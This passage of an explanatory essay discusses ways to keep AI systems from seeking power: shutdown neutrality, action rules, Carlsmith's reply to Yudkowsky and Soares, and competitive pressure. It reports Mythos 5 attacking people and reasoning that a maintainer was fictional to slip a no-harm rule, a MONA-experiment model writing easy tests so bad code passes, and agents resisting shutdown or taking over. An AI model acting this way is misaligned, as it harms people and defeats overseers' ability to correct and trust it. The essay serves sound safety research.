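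How much this matters depends on what counts as shutdown. If a flat battery counts, a neutral delivery robot may not recharge. If only the official shutdown button counts, this matters less, but the agent may still try to prevent other interruptions. A neutral agent could also build a helper that isn't neutral, though it would have no reason to make an extra effort to hide the helper from people.

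Tests will have to cover far more than grid worlds. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test, which should make it easier to check how agents behave during realistic work.

### Rules about actions

A system can have rules about what it does as well as goals about what happens. A system with the goal of minimising lying might tell one lie now to prevent five later. A system with a rule against lying rejects any action that is itself a lie, even if doing so will predictably lead it to tell five lies later.

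Carlsmith thinks an AI system should obey the instruction it has now, even if that instruction is to shut down and it will then never obey another. Such a system can still work hard towards a distant outcome when someone asks it to, but it does so because that is part of following the instruction.

Some evidence suggests that rules help. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped Mythos 5 from attacking in most of UK AISI's replays, but Anthropic found that the effect of such reminders can fade within a few turns.

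The usual objection is that a determined system will find a harmful plan that the rules don't forbid, which researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbour". For example, a system that is forbidden to lie might mislead people with carefully chosen truths. Mythos 5 did something related when it found reasons to believe that the maintainer was fictional, because a rule against harming real people doesn't protect anyone the system has decided isn't real.

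It is also hard to decide how much weight a rule should have. If the weight is too low, a goal with enough weight will override the rule. If the rule is absolute, the system may put avoiding the slightest chance of breaking it above everything else. A system that must never risk saying anything false could end up saying almost nothing. Carlsmith would give rules a large but finite weight, which somebody would still have to set correctly.

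### Strange motives and safe behaviour

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI systems a complicated mix of alien drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives will take over the world and turn it into something worthless to us. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he published his reply, accepts much of this. He agrees that training may well produce strange motives, and that the result could be terrible if a machine optimised a slightly wrong long-term goal extremely hard.

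Developers need a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power in the situations it actually meets. This leaves much more room for error than having to give an AI perfect long-term goals. Carlsmith observes that by the usual argument, even an AI with perfect goals of this kind would take over the world, since it could do more good that way.

Image classifiers have this kind of tolerance. They don't recognise cats quite as humans do, and it is possible to construct pictures that fool them but wouldn't fool a person. They still recognise new photographs of cats well enough to be useful. Carlsmith also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI is dangerous only if one of those cases comes up and it then does something catastrophic rather than merely odd.

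Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with many drives will probably have at least one that is open-ended, so it could always use more resources. Carlsmith replies that a system can want more without trying to take over. By the earlier formula, it should try when p − k > c, where p is its chance of success, k is the weight it gives to the harm, and c is what it gets by cooperating. Developers can lower p by restricting what the system can do, and they can also raise k and c. An open-ended drive makes power attractive, but the decision still depends on all three.

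A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár supports the pessimistic side. They assume that training determines a system's values only in the situations it encounters, and that every set of values consistent with training is equally likely. If the system is far-sighted enough and faces a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on in many ways, most of those sets of values favour carrying on. Thorstad objects to the assumption that training leaves values in new situations open. Someone who has learned not to steal goats also knows not to steal an unattended albino snake, and language models also apply what they have learned to new cases. Thorstad is right that the assumption is too strong, but systems sometimes carry over the wrong lesson, as the maze agents did with their useless keys.

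Carlsmith's argument is convincing for systems of roughly current ability, because people can study much of their behaviour and correct what goes wrong. It is weaker if a system behaves well during tests because it is waiting for a better opportunity, and Carlsmith doesn't claim to have solved that problem. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down power, and hopes that earlier systems will help people find a better approach.

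### Longer and harder tasks

Someone who accepts all of this for a household robot may still doubt it for a machine that is supposed to end all disease. A system that reliably achieves something humanity has failed to achieve must, almost by definition, find routes that people haven't found. Many of these would involve getting resources or changing people's minds. The people in charge would also find it hard to tell a brilliant step from a harmful one.

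Most of the limits get weaker in this way. The quantiliser's guarantee weakens as good plans become rarer, MONA's overseers have to understand each step, and the person with the off switch has to be right more often than the robot. Rules have more gaps when there are more possible plans. Shutdown neutrality depends less on people understanding the plan, but it limits the system's usefulness more when long runs achieve much more than short ones.

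This doesn't show that hard tasks are impossible to do safely. People finish enormous projects by dividing them into parts that somebody can check, and a new drug goes through trials no matter who discovered it. An important open question is how many valuable tasks people can divide up this way.

Long commercial projects also needn't involve unlimited ambitions, and Carlsmith, like Grace, doubts that there is much demand for machines with very distant goals. But a goal only a few years away may be enough to motivate a system to take control. If it could do so within one year, taking control would help it meet a three-year profit target.

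### Would competition remove the limits?

A company that accepts any of these limits bears the drawbacks, while much of the benefit goes to other people. A rival whose agents run longer, search harder and consult people less often may have the better product.

Rivals also make tasks harder. A system that places campaign advertisements might be harmless when it only has to beat human campaigners. Once the other party has a similar system, winning means beating a powerful AI, and each side has a reason to loosen its system's limits.

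A company may even remove a limit that improves its product. In MONA's third experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests that bad code could pass, which raised its measured score. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but did better on hidden tests of whether the code worked, so anyone choosing between the two by training score would have picked the worse model.

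Competition can also favour some safety limits. Customers don't want an agent that attacks strangers, since they may be held responsible. Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 did, so commercial pressure has not removed that limit so far. The limits most at risk are probably those whose benefits customers can't see, such as neutrality about shutdown or a ban on plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

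Governments can require every company to take the same precautions, which removes much of the disadvantage of being careful. California restricted a single company in a similar way when it barred Waymo from its freeways, but only after a series of publicly visible incidents. An agent that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction wouldn't cause such incidents in time for regulators to act.
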